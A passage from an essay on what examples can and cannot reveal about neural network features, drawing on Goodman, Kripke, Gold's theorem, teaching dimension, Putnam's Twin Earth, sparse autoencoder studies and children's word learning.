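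This can make a learner certain of something false, as the sixteen sentences show. Call a sentence "matched" if it has both a unit and a digit, or neither. A second learner describes sentences by whether they are matched, come from a recipe, contain a digit and are in the past tense. This loses no information, because whether a sentence is matched and whether it has a digit together determine whether it has a unit. Like the original learner, the second considers only conjunctions, of which there are again 81. But the milk sentence is matched and the sugar sentence isn't, so the only attribute they share in this vocabulary is the recipe. Two candidates remain, "recipe" and "every sentence". Both include "Add 2 eggs", so the second learner is wrongly certain that the feature will activate on it, while the original learner was still undecided after seeing the same two sentences.

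Goodman answered that we should generalise with words that have a long record of use in successful predictions, as "green" has and "grue" has not. This restriction comes from the history of a language rather than from the emeralds.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), applied similar reasoning to what a person means by a word. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", where

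x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

so the answer that agrees with their past meaning is 5. Every sum they have ever done fits both functions.

The person might reply that they learnt a rule, not a list of sums: to add two numbers, put two heaps together and count the result. Kripke's sceptic asks what they meant by "count". Perhaps they meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the two heaps had 57 or more things in it. All their past counting fits this as well. Wittgenstein had noted that an explanation in words can also be misunderstood.

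Goodman and Kripke establish that the biases that make "green" and "plus" the natural choices must come from somewhere other than the examples, though neither argument gives anyone a reason to expect blue emeralds. People share many of these biases, but two learners with different biases can see the same examples and reach different concepts.

### Teaching a machine what a smile is

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, argued that what a set of examples leaves open could matter a great deal when the learner is a machine. He was responding to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that engineers train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent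 machine would recognise expressions better than people do, and that pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine trained on eleven pictures, with three smiles as positive examples and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine must then classify eleven new things, including a fourth human smile and two molecular smiley faces. One classification counts only the human smile as a smile and another also counts the molecular faces, but both fit all the training pictures. He concludes that the machine's choice between them depends on how it generalises rather than on the pictures, and that the correct choice depends on what the programmers wanted. Telling a smile from a molecular smiley face is easy, as Hibbard said, but the machine also has to treat that difference as relevant to the classification.

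None of the negatives in this set is a near miss, since a car looks nothing like a smile. One remedy would be to add drawings and sculptures of smiling faces, labelled as negatives. Yudkowsky replies that people can't list all the borderline cases in advance, because new technology creates cases that nobody has thought about. He points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not show a machine how to judge a patient on life support, because no such patient existed then.

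He also retells a story, which may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 200 photographs, trained the network on half and found that it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, and the network had learnt to recognise the weather. Testing on the other half could not reveal the mistake, because the weather matched the presence of tanks there too. A wrong label for a feature can pass a test on unseen text for the same reason, if the text comes from the same collection as the examples.

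Counting candidates shows only that the examples don't determine which one is right, not that a learner will choose badly. Present-day language models correctly distinguish Yudkowsky's molecular smiley face from a person smiling. But they were trained on an enormous amount of text about smiles and what people value, so their success is not evidence that eleven pictures would have been enough.

### Learning from positive examples alone

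Example sets normally contain no negative examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what could be learned from an unlimited supply of such evidence, and in particular whether a child who hears only correct sentences could work out which sentences are incorrect. He treated a language as a set of sentences, so his results apply to any extension.

In Gold's model, the learner sees members of a set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member appears eventually. After each one, the learner guesses what the set is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes, even if the learner doesn't know that this point has been reached. A learner learns a class of sets if it succeeds on every set in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

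Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, states the central result as follows. Suppose a class contains an endless chain of sets, each strictly larger than the one before,

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …

and also contains L∞, the set of everything that appears anywhere in the chain. Then no learner can learn the class from positive examples.

For an example of such a chain, let L₁ contain only "1 kg", let L₂ contain "1 kg" and "2 kg", and so on, and let L∞ contain every whole number of kilograms. A teacher can defeat any learner by repeating "1 kg" until the learner guesses L₁, then mixing in "2 kg" until the learner guesses L₂, then "3 kg", and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess, the teacher keeps showing examples from that set, and the learner never learns it. If the learner always makes the next guess, every whole number of kilograms eventually appears, so the examples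 come from L∞ and the learner never settles on it. A learner who jumps to L∞ after "3 kg" will be right if the set is L∞ but wrong forever if it is L₃, because no positive example contradicts a guess that is too broad.

The same chain is easy to learn from labelled examples, since a single "4 kg" marked as negative rules out L∞. Gold found that labels make a large difference in general. According to the abstract of his paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the context-sensitive languages, a rich class, are learnable when the learner is told whether each string belongs to the language. Not even the regular languages are learnable from positive examples alone, although a machine with a small fixed memory can recognise each of them.

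Johnson describes several common misreadings of the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class are nested, but some writers took the theorem to mean that certain languages are too complex to learn. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner who always guesses it, and even an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence. The theorem also covers every learner, including one who prefers narrow guesses or expects certain kinds of rule, though others supposed that it applies only to learners without biases. A preference determines which languages in the class the learner gets right, but to learn every possible language, the learner needs to know that some of the others in the class are impossible.

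The theorem requires infinitely many possible inputs, and a real network has only finitely many. If there are only sixteen possible sentences, a learner can always succeed in Gold's sense by guessing that the feature activates on exactly the sentences they have seen activate it. But that guess is wrong until they have seen every sentence that activates the feature, and it never predicts an activation on a new sentence, though such predictions are the reason for studying examples.

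### When positives are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that separates the classes that are learnable from positives from those that are not. It concerns a kind of finite sample that she called a *telltale*. A finite set T is a telltale for a set L if T is part of L and no other set L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊂ L

Once the learner has seen the telltale T, no candidate narrower than L contains all the examples. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, explain that a class is learnable from positive examples alone only if every set in it has a telltale, and that this condition is sufficient if a computer program can list the telltales' members. The set of all whole numbers of kilograms has no telltale in the chain above, because any finite sample of it also fits in one of the smaller sets.

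Among the conjunctions, the milk and sugar sentences form a telltale for "unit in a recipe", because the other three candidates that fit them are all broader. A learner who always chooses the narrowest conjunction that fits will therefore find the right one from two positives and no negatives. But the learner has to trust that policy, since the examples would have been the same if the feature had responded to units everywhere. Lange and colleagues also describe classes for which the policy fails, because a program cannot learn them from positives unless it sometimes guesses too broadly.

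The condition matters for neurons that respond to several unrelated subjects, such as the one that was active on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The extension of such a neuron is a union of simpler sets. Lange and colleagues report that if each possible example belongs to only finitely many of the simpler sets, then unions of up to k of them can be learned from positive examples alone, for any fixed k. If the number of sets in a union has no limit, the unions may not be learnable. A reader who knows that a neuron responds to at most four subjects is therefore much better placed to learn its extension than one who has to allow for any number, even if both see the same examples.

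### How many examples does a good teacher need?

Gold's learner has to cope with examples in any order. A teacher who knows the concept could choose them well, as with the two near misses above. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few labelled examples such a teacher would need. A teaching set for a concept is a set of examples that rules out every other candidate in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest concept:

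TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |S| : Cons(S, C) = {c} }

If a concept can be any subset of the sixteen sentences, the teaching dimension is 16, because the teacher has to show every one. For a conjunction of r attributes out of n, Goldman and Kearns proved that the smallest teaching set has min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. In the worked case r is 2 and n is 4, so the four sentences in the table are the fewest possible. The two positives agree on the required attributes and differ on all the others, which shows that the others don't matter. Each negative changes one of the required attributes. Fewer than r negatives can't be enough, because a learner could account for each one by requiring a single attribute that the sentence lacks, and would end up with a broader conjunction that also fits.

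Similarly, when the concept is a rectangle on a grid, two positive examples at opposite corners prove that it is at least that large, and four negative examples just outside it, one for each side, prove that it is no larger. Six examples are therefore enough to specify a rectangle of any size, and 2 + 2d are enough in d dimensions.

A small change to the class can greatly change how many examples are needed. Suppose there are seventeen candidates for the sixteen sentences: one feature that activates on all of them, and sixteen others that each activate on all but a different one. To teach the first feature, the teacher must show all sixteen sentences, because each sentence rules out only one rival. If that feature is removed from the class, a single negative example identifies any of the others, so the teaching dimension falls from 16 to 1.

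At the other extreme, *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports an infinite class in which no concept can be singled out by a finite set of examples, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1. The VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a continuous scale show how this can happen. If a feature activates on every weight above some limit, and 2.1 kg does not activate it but 2.2 kg does, the limit could be anywhere in between, and closer examples narrow that range without ever reducing it to a single value.

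Goldman and Kearns require their examples to work for every learner whose choices fit the evidence, even one who always makes the least helpful choice. Zilles and colleagues consider a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help. In their illustration, as in the milk and sugar sentences, two positive examples with four attributes agree on two of them, which leaves four possible conjunctions. They expect most people to choose the conjunction that requires both shared attributes, because a helpful teacher would have varied any attribute that did not matter. With this assumption, two examples are enough to identify any conjunction, however many attributes there are.

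The assumption is reasonable for a human teacher but doubtful for a feature, because nobody chose the feature's top examples to be instructive. If they all come from recipes, the feature may require a recipe, or the collection of text may contain a lot of recipes. A researcher could try to choose better examples, but would need to know the concept already. Even then, finding the smallest teaching set is computationally hard in general. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to a well-known covering problem, in which each example covers the rival concepts it rules out. Repeatedly choosing the example that rules out the most remaining rivals gets reasonably close to the smallest set.

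"Probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, is a weaker standard than finding the exact extension. A learner only has to be right about most inputs, with high probability. This standard can be too easy to meet for features that are rarely active. For instance, someone who guessed that feature 1000 of GPT-2 small never activates would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

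### Asking whether this one counts

A learner who can ask questions doesn't need a teacher to choose the examples. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls the simplest kind of question a *membership query*, in which the learner picks an input and finds out whether it belongs to the concept. To query a feature, the learner writes a sentence, runs it through the network and reads the feature's activation.

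Suppose the learner has seen only "Add 250 ml of milk" and knows that the feature is a conjunction. They can change one attribute at a time and ask whether the feature is still active. It stays active when they remove the digit or change the tense, and becomes inactive when they remove the unit or the recipe. After one positive example and four questions, they know that the concept is "unit in a recipe". A teacher who already knew the concept would have needed four examples, one fewer than the learner used. Goldman and Kearns show that the learner can never use fewer examples than the teacher needs. The sentences and answers that identify the concept are themselves a teaching set, so there must be at least as many of them as there are examples in the smallest teaching set.

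Starting with a positive example can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. A conjunction that specifies all four attributes covers only one of sixteen sentences, and a learner without an example might have to query fifteen sentences to find it. Angluin proves that the worst case for n attributes is 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is more than a trillion when n is 40. With one positive example, 40 queries are enough. Example sets therefore complement membership queries, because a rarely active feature is hard to find by guessing and its top examples provide a starting point.

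One starting example is not enough for a neuron that responds to several subjects. A learner who starts with a citation and varies it will find out which attributes of citations matter, but may never discover that the neuron also responds to Korean. Angluin's solution adds the *equivalence query*, in which the learner proposes a complete description and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. If a concept is made up of m alternatives, each requiring certain attributes out of n to be present, the learner can identify it with m + 1 equivalence queries and at most mn membership queries. For four subjects and forty attributes, that is 5 equivalence queries and at most 160 membership queries. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a feature directly, so Angluin suggests testing the proposed description on randomly drawn inputs instead. The scorer does roughly this with a label, but random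 text may take a long time to produce a counterexample in Korean.

Membership queries also require inputs that differ in specific ways. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where an artificial image with exactly the required properties may be hard to produce. Sentences are easier to write, but removing a recipe from a sentence without changing anything else is harder than switching an attribute from yes to no.

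The learner's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the feature is a conjunction. Suppose it instead activates on any sentence that has a unit or comes from a recipe. Starting again from the milk sentence, the learner removes the unit, and the feature still activates because of the recipe. They remove the recipe instead, and it still activates because of the unit. Changing the digit or the tense makes no difference either. The learner concludes that no attribute matters and that the feature activates on every sentence, which is wrong for four of the sixteen. Asking about a sentence with neither a unit nor a recipe would show that no conjunction fits, but a learner who was sure of the assumption would have no reason to ask.

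## If the network already settles when a feature fires, what is left for examples to do?

A learner who wrongly concludes that a feature activates on every sentence can discover the mistake by running one more sentence through the network. A feature is a computable function, so anyone who has the model can calculate its activation on any input, including inputs nobody has tried. The phrase "whatever feature 1000 responds to" therefore refers to something definite, even if nobody can put it into words. On this view, the ambiguity of examples does little harm, because the network already determines which inputs activate the feature and the examples only have to convey this.

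The reply is enough to answer Kripke's sceptic, who asked whether a person had meant "plus" or "quus". Nobody meant anything by feature 1000, so the corresponding question is only what the network computes. Kripke also pointed out that a real adding machine can break down. Calling its output an error then assumes something about what its designer intended. But nobody intended feature 1000 to respond to anything in particular, so none of its activations can be errors in this sense.

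### Samples of water and gold

The reply resembles an account of words such as "water" that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed around 1970. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, considers a speaker who points to the liquid in a glass and says it is called water. The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid. Whether something is the same liquid depends on its important physical properties, which speakers may not know.

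Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth might have had the same thoughts about "water" as a speaker on Twin Earth. Putnam argues that the word still applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because the samples were different.

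Kripke gives a similar account of gold in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970. Speakers might introduce the word as the name of the substance found in certain items, or at least in "almost all of them". The qualification allows for some fool's gold among them, which speakers can exclude once they discover it is a different substance.

Features differ from gold in this respect. Paulo and colleagues' explainer gave a label about buffers to a feature that also activates on "Buffy". If the feature's name worked like "gold", a researcher could keep the label and dismiss "Buffy" as a lookalike, as we do with fool's gold. But if the name refers to whatever activates the feature, "Buffy" belongs to its extension as much as "buffer" does. Researchers also don't need a sample to fix the reference, since the layer and serial number already identify the function.

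It is unclear how many ordinary words work as Kripke and Putnam described. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, told people about medieval biologists who saw wildebeest, misunderstood them, and described a scaly, bull-like animal with poisonous breath called the "catoblepas". The word refers to wildebeest if the sample fixes its reference, and to nothing if the description does. Devitt and Porter had hoped to confirm the sample theory, but people's use of the word gave some support to both theories, and some people contradicted themselves. They concluded that no single theory fits all such terms, though they also blamed the contradictions on testing an unfamiliar word with a fantastical story. Researchers naming a feature can avoid this uncertainty by stipulating that the name refers to the function.

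### The qua problem

Suppose someone points to an echidna and introduces a name for "that kind of thing". The animal is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate, and the sample doesn't show which of these kinds the name covers. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made this difficulty widely known as the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker might be naming the animal as an echidna or as a mammal. They concluded that the speaker must also have some description in mind, such as "species of animal".

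Kripke's remarks on colour suggest a possible solution to the problem. In *Naming and Necessity* he proposes that "yellowness" refers to whatever property of objects normally causes people to see them as yellow, and he leaves it to physicists to identify that property. A researcher could similarly say that feature 1000 stands for whatever property of a text causes the feature to activate.

Max Deutsch made a general argument of this kind in 2023, which Papic (2024) describes and rejects in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat causes the break, not the acidity. Deutsch argued that a man who meets an elephant and names it similarly does so because it is an elephant, not because it is loud, so the name covers elephants. Papic replies that a property is causally relevant if the effect would not have happened without it, and that many properties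 meet this condition. The beaker's shape and the thickness of its glass also contributed to the break. Every step between seeing the elephant and speaking is also relevant to the naming, so causation doesn't single out the one property that the name needs to refer to.

Features are an easier case than Deutsch's elephant because researchers can run the test instead of imagining it. Suppose a neuron activates on a photograph of an echidna. If it also activates on a platypus but not on a dog, it is not responding to mammals in general. If it activates on a hedgehog, spines may matter more than ancestry. Researchers can in principle separate any two kinds that have different members, so the function solves the qua problem for the feature's extension.

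But the function doesn't single out one cause. The neuron may activate because of the echidna's spines, a pattern of light and dark, and activity in earlier layers, and removing any one of these might stop it from activating. Papic's test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough, as when two snipers hit the same target. She sets these cases aside because they are rare in naming. They may be more common in networks, where a feature might activate on any sentence that either has a unit or comes from a recipe.

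### Referring to a feature without understanding it

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he could rely on other speakers who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. In the same way, people can buy and wear gold without knowing how to test it.

Someone who knows feature 1000 only by its number is in Putnam's position, with the network in place of the expert. They can use the network to check whether any sentence activates the feature, but they may be unable to predict a single activation themselves. Examples are supposed to teach them to make these predictions. The ambiguities of aspect and continuation return here, because the reader can still be wrong about which inputs belong to the feature even though the network determines this.

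The comparison with gold may also be too optimistic. Chemists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79, a short description that identifies gold better than the original sample did. The weights of an SAE feature and of the layers before it completely specify the feature's function, but nobody could sort sentences by reading those weights, and there may be no shorter accurate description.

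Some features do not follow the pattern their examples suggest. Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. They found 82 that activated on no more than half of the new texts a language model had written to resemble their examples. When people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, they rated 79 percent of the texts indistinguishable from the examples. A reader who correctly saw what the examples had in common would still have expected these texts to activate the feature.

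### How much activation counts?

"Whatever feature 1000 responds to" is definite only once someone has chosen an activation threshold. Zero looks like a natural choice for an SAE, because nearly all of its activations are exactly zero. But where the zeros fall depends on how researchers designed the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested designs with different rules:

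- A ReLU SAE counts a feature as active whenever the value computed for it is positive.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold that this value has to exceed.
- A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, so whether one is active depends on how strongly the others respond to the same input.
- A BatchTopK SAE selects the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so during training a feature's activity on one text can depend on which other texts are in the batch.

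Researchers also have to specify the whole input. In one SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15 percent of features never activated on 256-token pieces of text, but only 5 percent never activated on 1,024-token pieces. Tian and colleagues found that many features did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples, and excluded those features from their study. A snippet shown to a reader may therefore fall outside a feature's extension even though the full passage belongs to it.

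One could avoid thresholds by treating a feature as a quantity, like temperature. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke notes that one body is hotter than another if its molecules have a higher average kinetic energy, which doesn't require a list of hot things. A page of examples could show the activation beside each one. The reader would then have to learn how strongly the feature responds as well as when. Paulo and colleagues think a yes or no is usually enough, because an SAE feature is inactive on almost every input and most of the variation in its activation is between zero and some typical positive value.

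### Does the model use the feature?

Unlike neurons, SAE features are "learned approximations of a model rather than intrinsic model components", as Tian and colleagues put it. An SAE feature's function is as definite as a neuron's, but it may not match anything the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each data point by combining about 20 of 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, and trained four SAE designs to recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

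Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs trained on one with versions in which one component was fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. A set of examples with an obvious common theme is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature. The result doesn't show that ordinary SAE features are arbitrary, because the other components of the restricted versions were still trained.

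The features also depend on the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the features of other SAEs. They found that features from a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they are not basic units.

Kripke allowed for similar failures with gold. If the items in the original sample turned out not to share one substance, speakers might decide that there were two kinds of gold, or stop using the word. This kind of failure is harder for researchers to notice with an SAE feature, because the feature's number still refers to a definite function whether or not the model uses that function.

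### Features with the same inputs and different effects

A feature's inputs can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, because an SAE computes the two separately. The SAE's encoder calculates the activations a from the model's internal state x, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct that state:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is the rule that sets most activations to zero, and the W and b terms are learned numbers. The feature's row of W_enc helps determine when it activates, and its column of W_dec determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Two features with the same row and bias but different columns could activate on the same inputs but push the output in different directions, in which case we couldn't distinguish them by the inputs that activate them.

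Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that can't be fully understood from its inputs. It activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The inputs and outputs together suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

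The researchers describe a feature's effects in two ways. The first, VocabProj, calculates

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. The highest scores in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The second method, TokenChange, is an intervention. The researchers run the model on random text, set the feature's activation to a high value, and record which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

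To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, then asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Descriptions based on top examples generally did worse on this test than those based on output tokens, but better on a test of which inputs activate the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

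The researchers also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output tokens expressed a broader concept than the examples did. For another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature, such as political events in the inputs and days, weeks and months in the outputs. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection.

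The tokens a feature promotes or suppresses can also help find inputs that the usual search misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no known activating inputs and wrote prompts based on these tokens. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the model's main stream of activity and 9 percent of those from its MLP layers, which hold its neurons. Most of the successful prompts were just a beginning-of-text marker followed by one token. The features they activated had lacked examples only because the data contained no suitable text.

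Input examples are an especially poor guide for *steering*, which means changing a feature's activation to influence what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature in one of Google's Gemma 2 language models that activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature in a later layer produced fluent text about a girl's hair, though none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among those it promoted. Arad and colleagues found few features that both activated on the words they promoted and strongly affected the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering scores rose by a factor of two to three. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) also argues for considering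 the output when choosing features to steer with. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well descriptions predicted a feature's inputs and how well they predicted its effects.

Inputs and effects matched better in a study of a driving model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers changed a traffic light from green to red, or added a stop sign or a pedestrian. The features that responded most to these changes also tended to increase braking when the researchers amplified them. But the researchers chose features that responded to reasons for stopping and then measured braking, so a close match is less surprising than it would be for a language model with thousands of possible next words.

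Interventions have limits too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that output tokens poorly describe features that are hard to put into words, such as a position in the text. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. In a test of precise edits to a model's behaviour, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random sparse autoencoders scored 0.73, about the same as the ordinary ones, which scored 0.72.

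### Does this answer Quine?

Interventions give researchers a kind of evidence that pointing to examples does not. Evans and Fodor argued against rival readings of "gavagai" by considering how the word combines with others, and interventions similarly test how a feature works with the rest of the network. Wittgenstein's brake lever, which is a lever only when connected to the mechanism, is a fairly good analogy for a feature.

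Examining a feature's effects on the network's outputs, as well as the inputs that activate it, still doesn't rule out Quine's alternatives. Suppose amplifying a neuron in a network that captions photographs makes the network write "rabbit". To conclude that the neuron stands for rabbits and not for undetached rabbit parts, we have to assume that the word refers to whole rabbits. The linguist who translated "gavagai" as "rabbit" made the same assumption.

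How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. If two descriptions of a feature agree about every activation and every effect, no experiment on the network can separate them, and either can be used to predict or steer the network. Quine would say there is no further fact about which is right. A researcher who wants to know whether the network has a concept of whole rabbits would have to show that the answer makes some difference to what the network does.

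## Why can people learn a word from a few examples, and does the same help exist for network features?

A child can learn the word "rabbit" from a few sightings, even though Quine's linguist has no proof that "gavagai" means rabbits. The child has a sense of which things are alike, expects new words to have certain kinds of meaning, and usually learns from someone who had a reason for pointing. Adults have similar expectations when they look at examples of a network feature. Whether these expectations help depends on how the network groups its inputs and how the examples were chosen.

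### A shared sense of similarity

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine argued that no creature could learn from examples without some inborn standard of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, so it must already treat the ellipse as more like the circle. If everything else seemed equally similar to the circle, the animal could not learn from the reward how to respond to anything new.

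People also judge similarity in much the same way, so one person can teach another a word by pointing to examples. Someone teaching "sepia" and someone learning it find roughly the same shades similar, so the learner's guess about a new shade usually agrees with the teacher's. Quine thought natural selection had made these standards of similarity suit the world, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die before reproducing. He added that science revises the standards, as when zoologists group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo even though it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

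The philosopher David Lewis thought part of the help comes from the world, because some properties are objectively more natural than others, as green is more natural than grue. He used this idea to account for meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, many properties may fit a person's words and thoughts equally well in purely formal respects, but the more natural ones are more eligible to be what the person refers to. On this view, someone who points at emeralds and says "green" means green even if their past usage fits grue just as well. The encyclopedia's entry *Natural Properties* notes that some philosophers reject the ranking because they think it projects human concerns onto the world.

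Lewis uses naturalness to choose between rival candidates for what a word means, but a network's calculations already fix a feature's extension. If a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, no theory of reference can make that mixture a natural kind. Naturalness would help a reader only if training tended to produce features that follow natural divisions.

There is some reason to expect a network's features to group things as people do. Training rewards a network for good predictions, much as natural selection rewarded Quine's creatures, and grouping things that share many properties helps because one property then predicts the others. But a language model has to predict text, and the best groupings for that may not be the ones people find natural. People's categories also vary with their purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the categories that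 mattered in human evolution are not always those of mature science.

### What children expect of a new word

Children seldom think "rabbit" means a rabbit's ears. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) cite a 1988 experiment in which Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel taught three-year-olds new words. The children took a new word to name a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. A child with this bias rejects "undetached rabbit part" as a meaning without evidence against it.

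Quine thought that children acquire such distinctions from grammar. He suggested that before they master words like "a" and "another", they treat "book" much like "water", as a name for a scattered portion of experience. *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1991) tested this idea on 24 two-year-olds, who still left out "a" or "the" before most nouns.

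The experimenter showed each child an unfamiliar object, such as a copper plumbing fixture, and gave it an invented name like "blicket". The child then chose between a plastic fixture of the same shape and some pieces of copper. In other trials, the experimenter named a substance such as hand cream, and the child chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same substance in a different arrangement.

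Children who had no grammatical clue to the word's meaning went by shape and number 93 percent of the time with objects. With substances, the children usually ignored both. Those who heard helpful grammar, such as "This is stad" without an "a", went by shape and number in only 38 percent of substance trials. How much grammar a child knew made no difference. Soja and colleagues concluded that the distinction between objects and substances guides word learning from the start. The result counts against Quine's account of how children learn, but not against his argument about reference, because anyone shown a whole plumbing fixture is also shown its undetached parts.

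Children also tend to assume that each thing has only one name, a bias called *mutual exclusivity*. In the usual test, a child sees a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, say a ball and a whisk, and hears "Show me the dax". Markman and Wachtel's three-year-olds chose the unfamiliar object about 80 percent of the time. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 48 papers and found a large average effect of 1.27 standard deviations.

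Experience seems to strengthen this bias. In one experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, 17-month-olds preferred the unfamiliar object but 14-month-olds preferred the familiar one. The researchers also found a stronger effect when they gave children more experience with the familiar object's name.

General expectations like these can also come from examples. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour can predict the contents of a new bag from a single marble. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) model this learning mathematically, and in some of their cases the learner acquires the general rule before the particular facts. A researcher who had studied hundreds of features from one network might learn what to expect of the next feature.

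### Do networks group things as people do?

The biases that help children learn words can mislead someone reading a feature's examples. Neuronpedia lists several features of GPT-2 small with labels about measurement. A reader who knew one of them and assumed mutual exclusivity would wrongly look for a different theme in the next feature's examples. The bias toward whole objects can mislead too. Its nearest equivalent in text is perhaps a bias toward whole words, and the Llama neuron with five labels seemed to respond to fragments such as "ab" and "LAB".

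Studies give mixed evidence on whether image networks group objects by shape, as people do. In 2017 Samuel Ritter and colleagues found that networks trained to classify photographs matched new objects by shape more than by colour, as children do. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test of shape against texture, using pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People went by shape about 96 percent of the time, but ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only about 22 percent of the time. Later networks came closer to people, and in 2023 Google reported 87 percent for ViT-22B, a much larger network. These tests concern a network's final answers, and its individual features could still group images in ways that people would not.

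Tian and colleagues found that most of the SAE features they examined activated on the majority of the lookalike texts, so an outside observer could roughly follow how the features grouped texts. But the researchers had selected features that scored well for interpretability, so the proportion among all features is probably lower. When a lookalike failed to activate a feature, people usually couldn't foresee this from how similar the texts seemed.

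A reader can thus expect many features to follow familiar groupings, but has to test new inputs on the network to find the exceptions.

### Three Dalmatians

Similarity and the whole-object bias still leave a learner with several possible meanings. If a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep", the word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Xu and Tenenbaum studied how people choose between such meanings.

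In one experiment, 22 university students saw photographs of one or three "feps" and tried to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Equivalent trials used peppers and trucks. After one example, the students chose 96 percent of the closest matches, such as other Dalmatians, and 76 percent of the pictures at the next level, such as other dogs. After three Dalmatians, they still chose 95 percent of the closest matches but only 16 percent of the other dogs. After three dogs of different kinds, they chose 91 percent of the other dogs, and after three different animals, they accepted most other animals as well.

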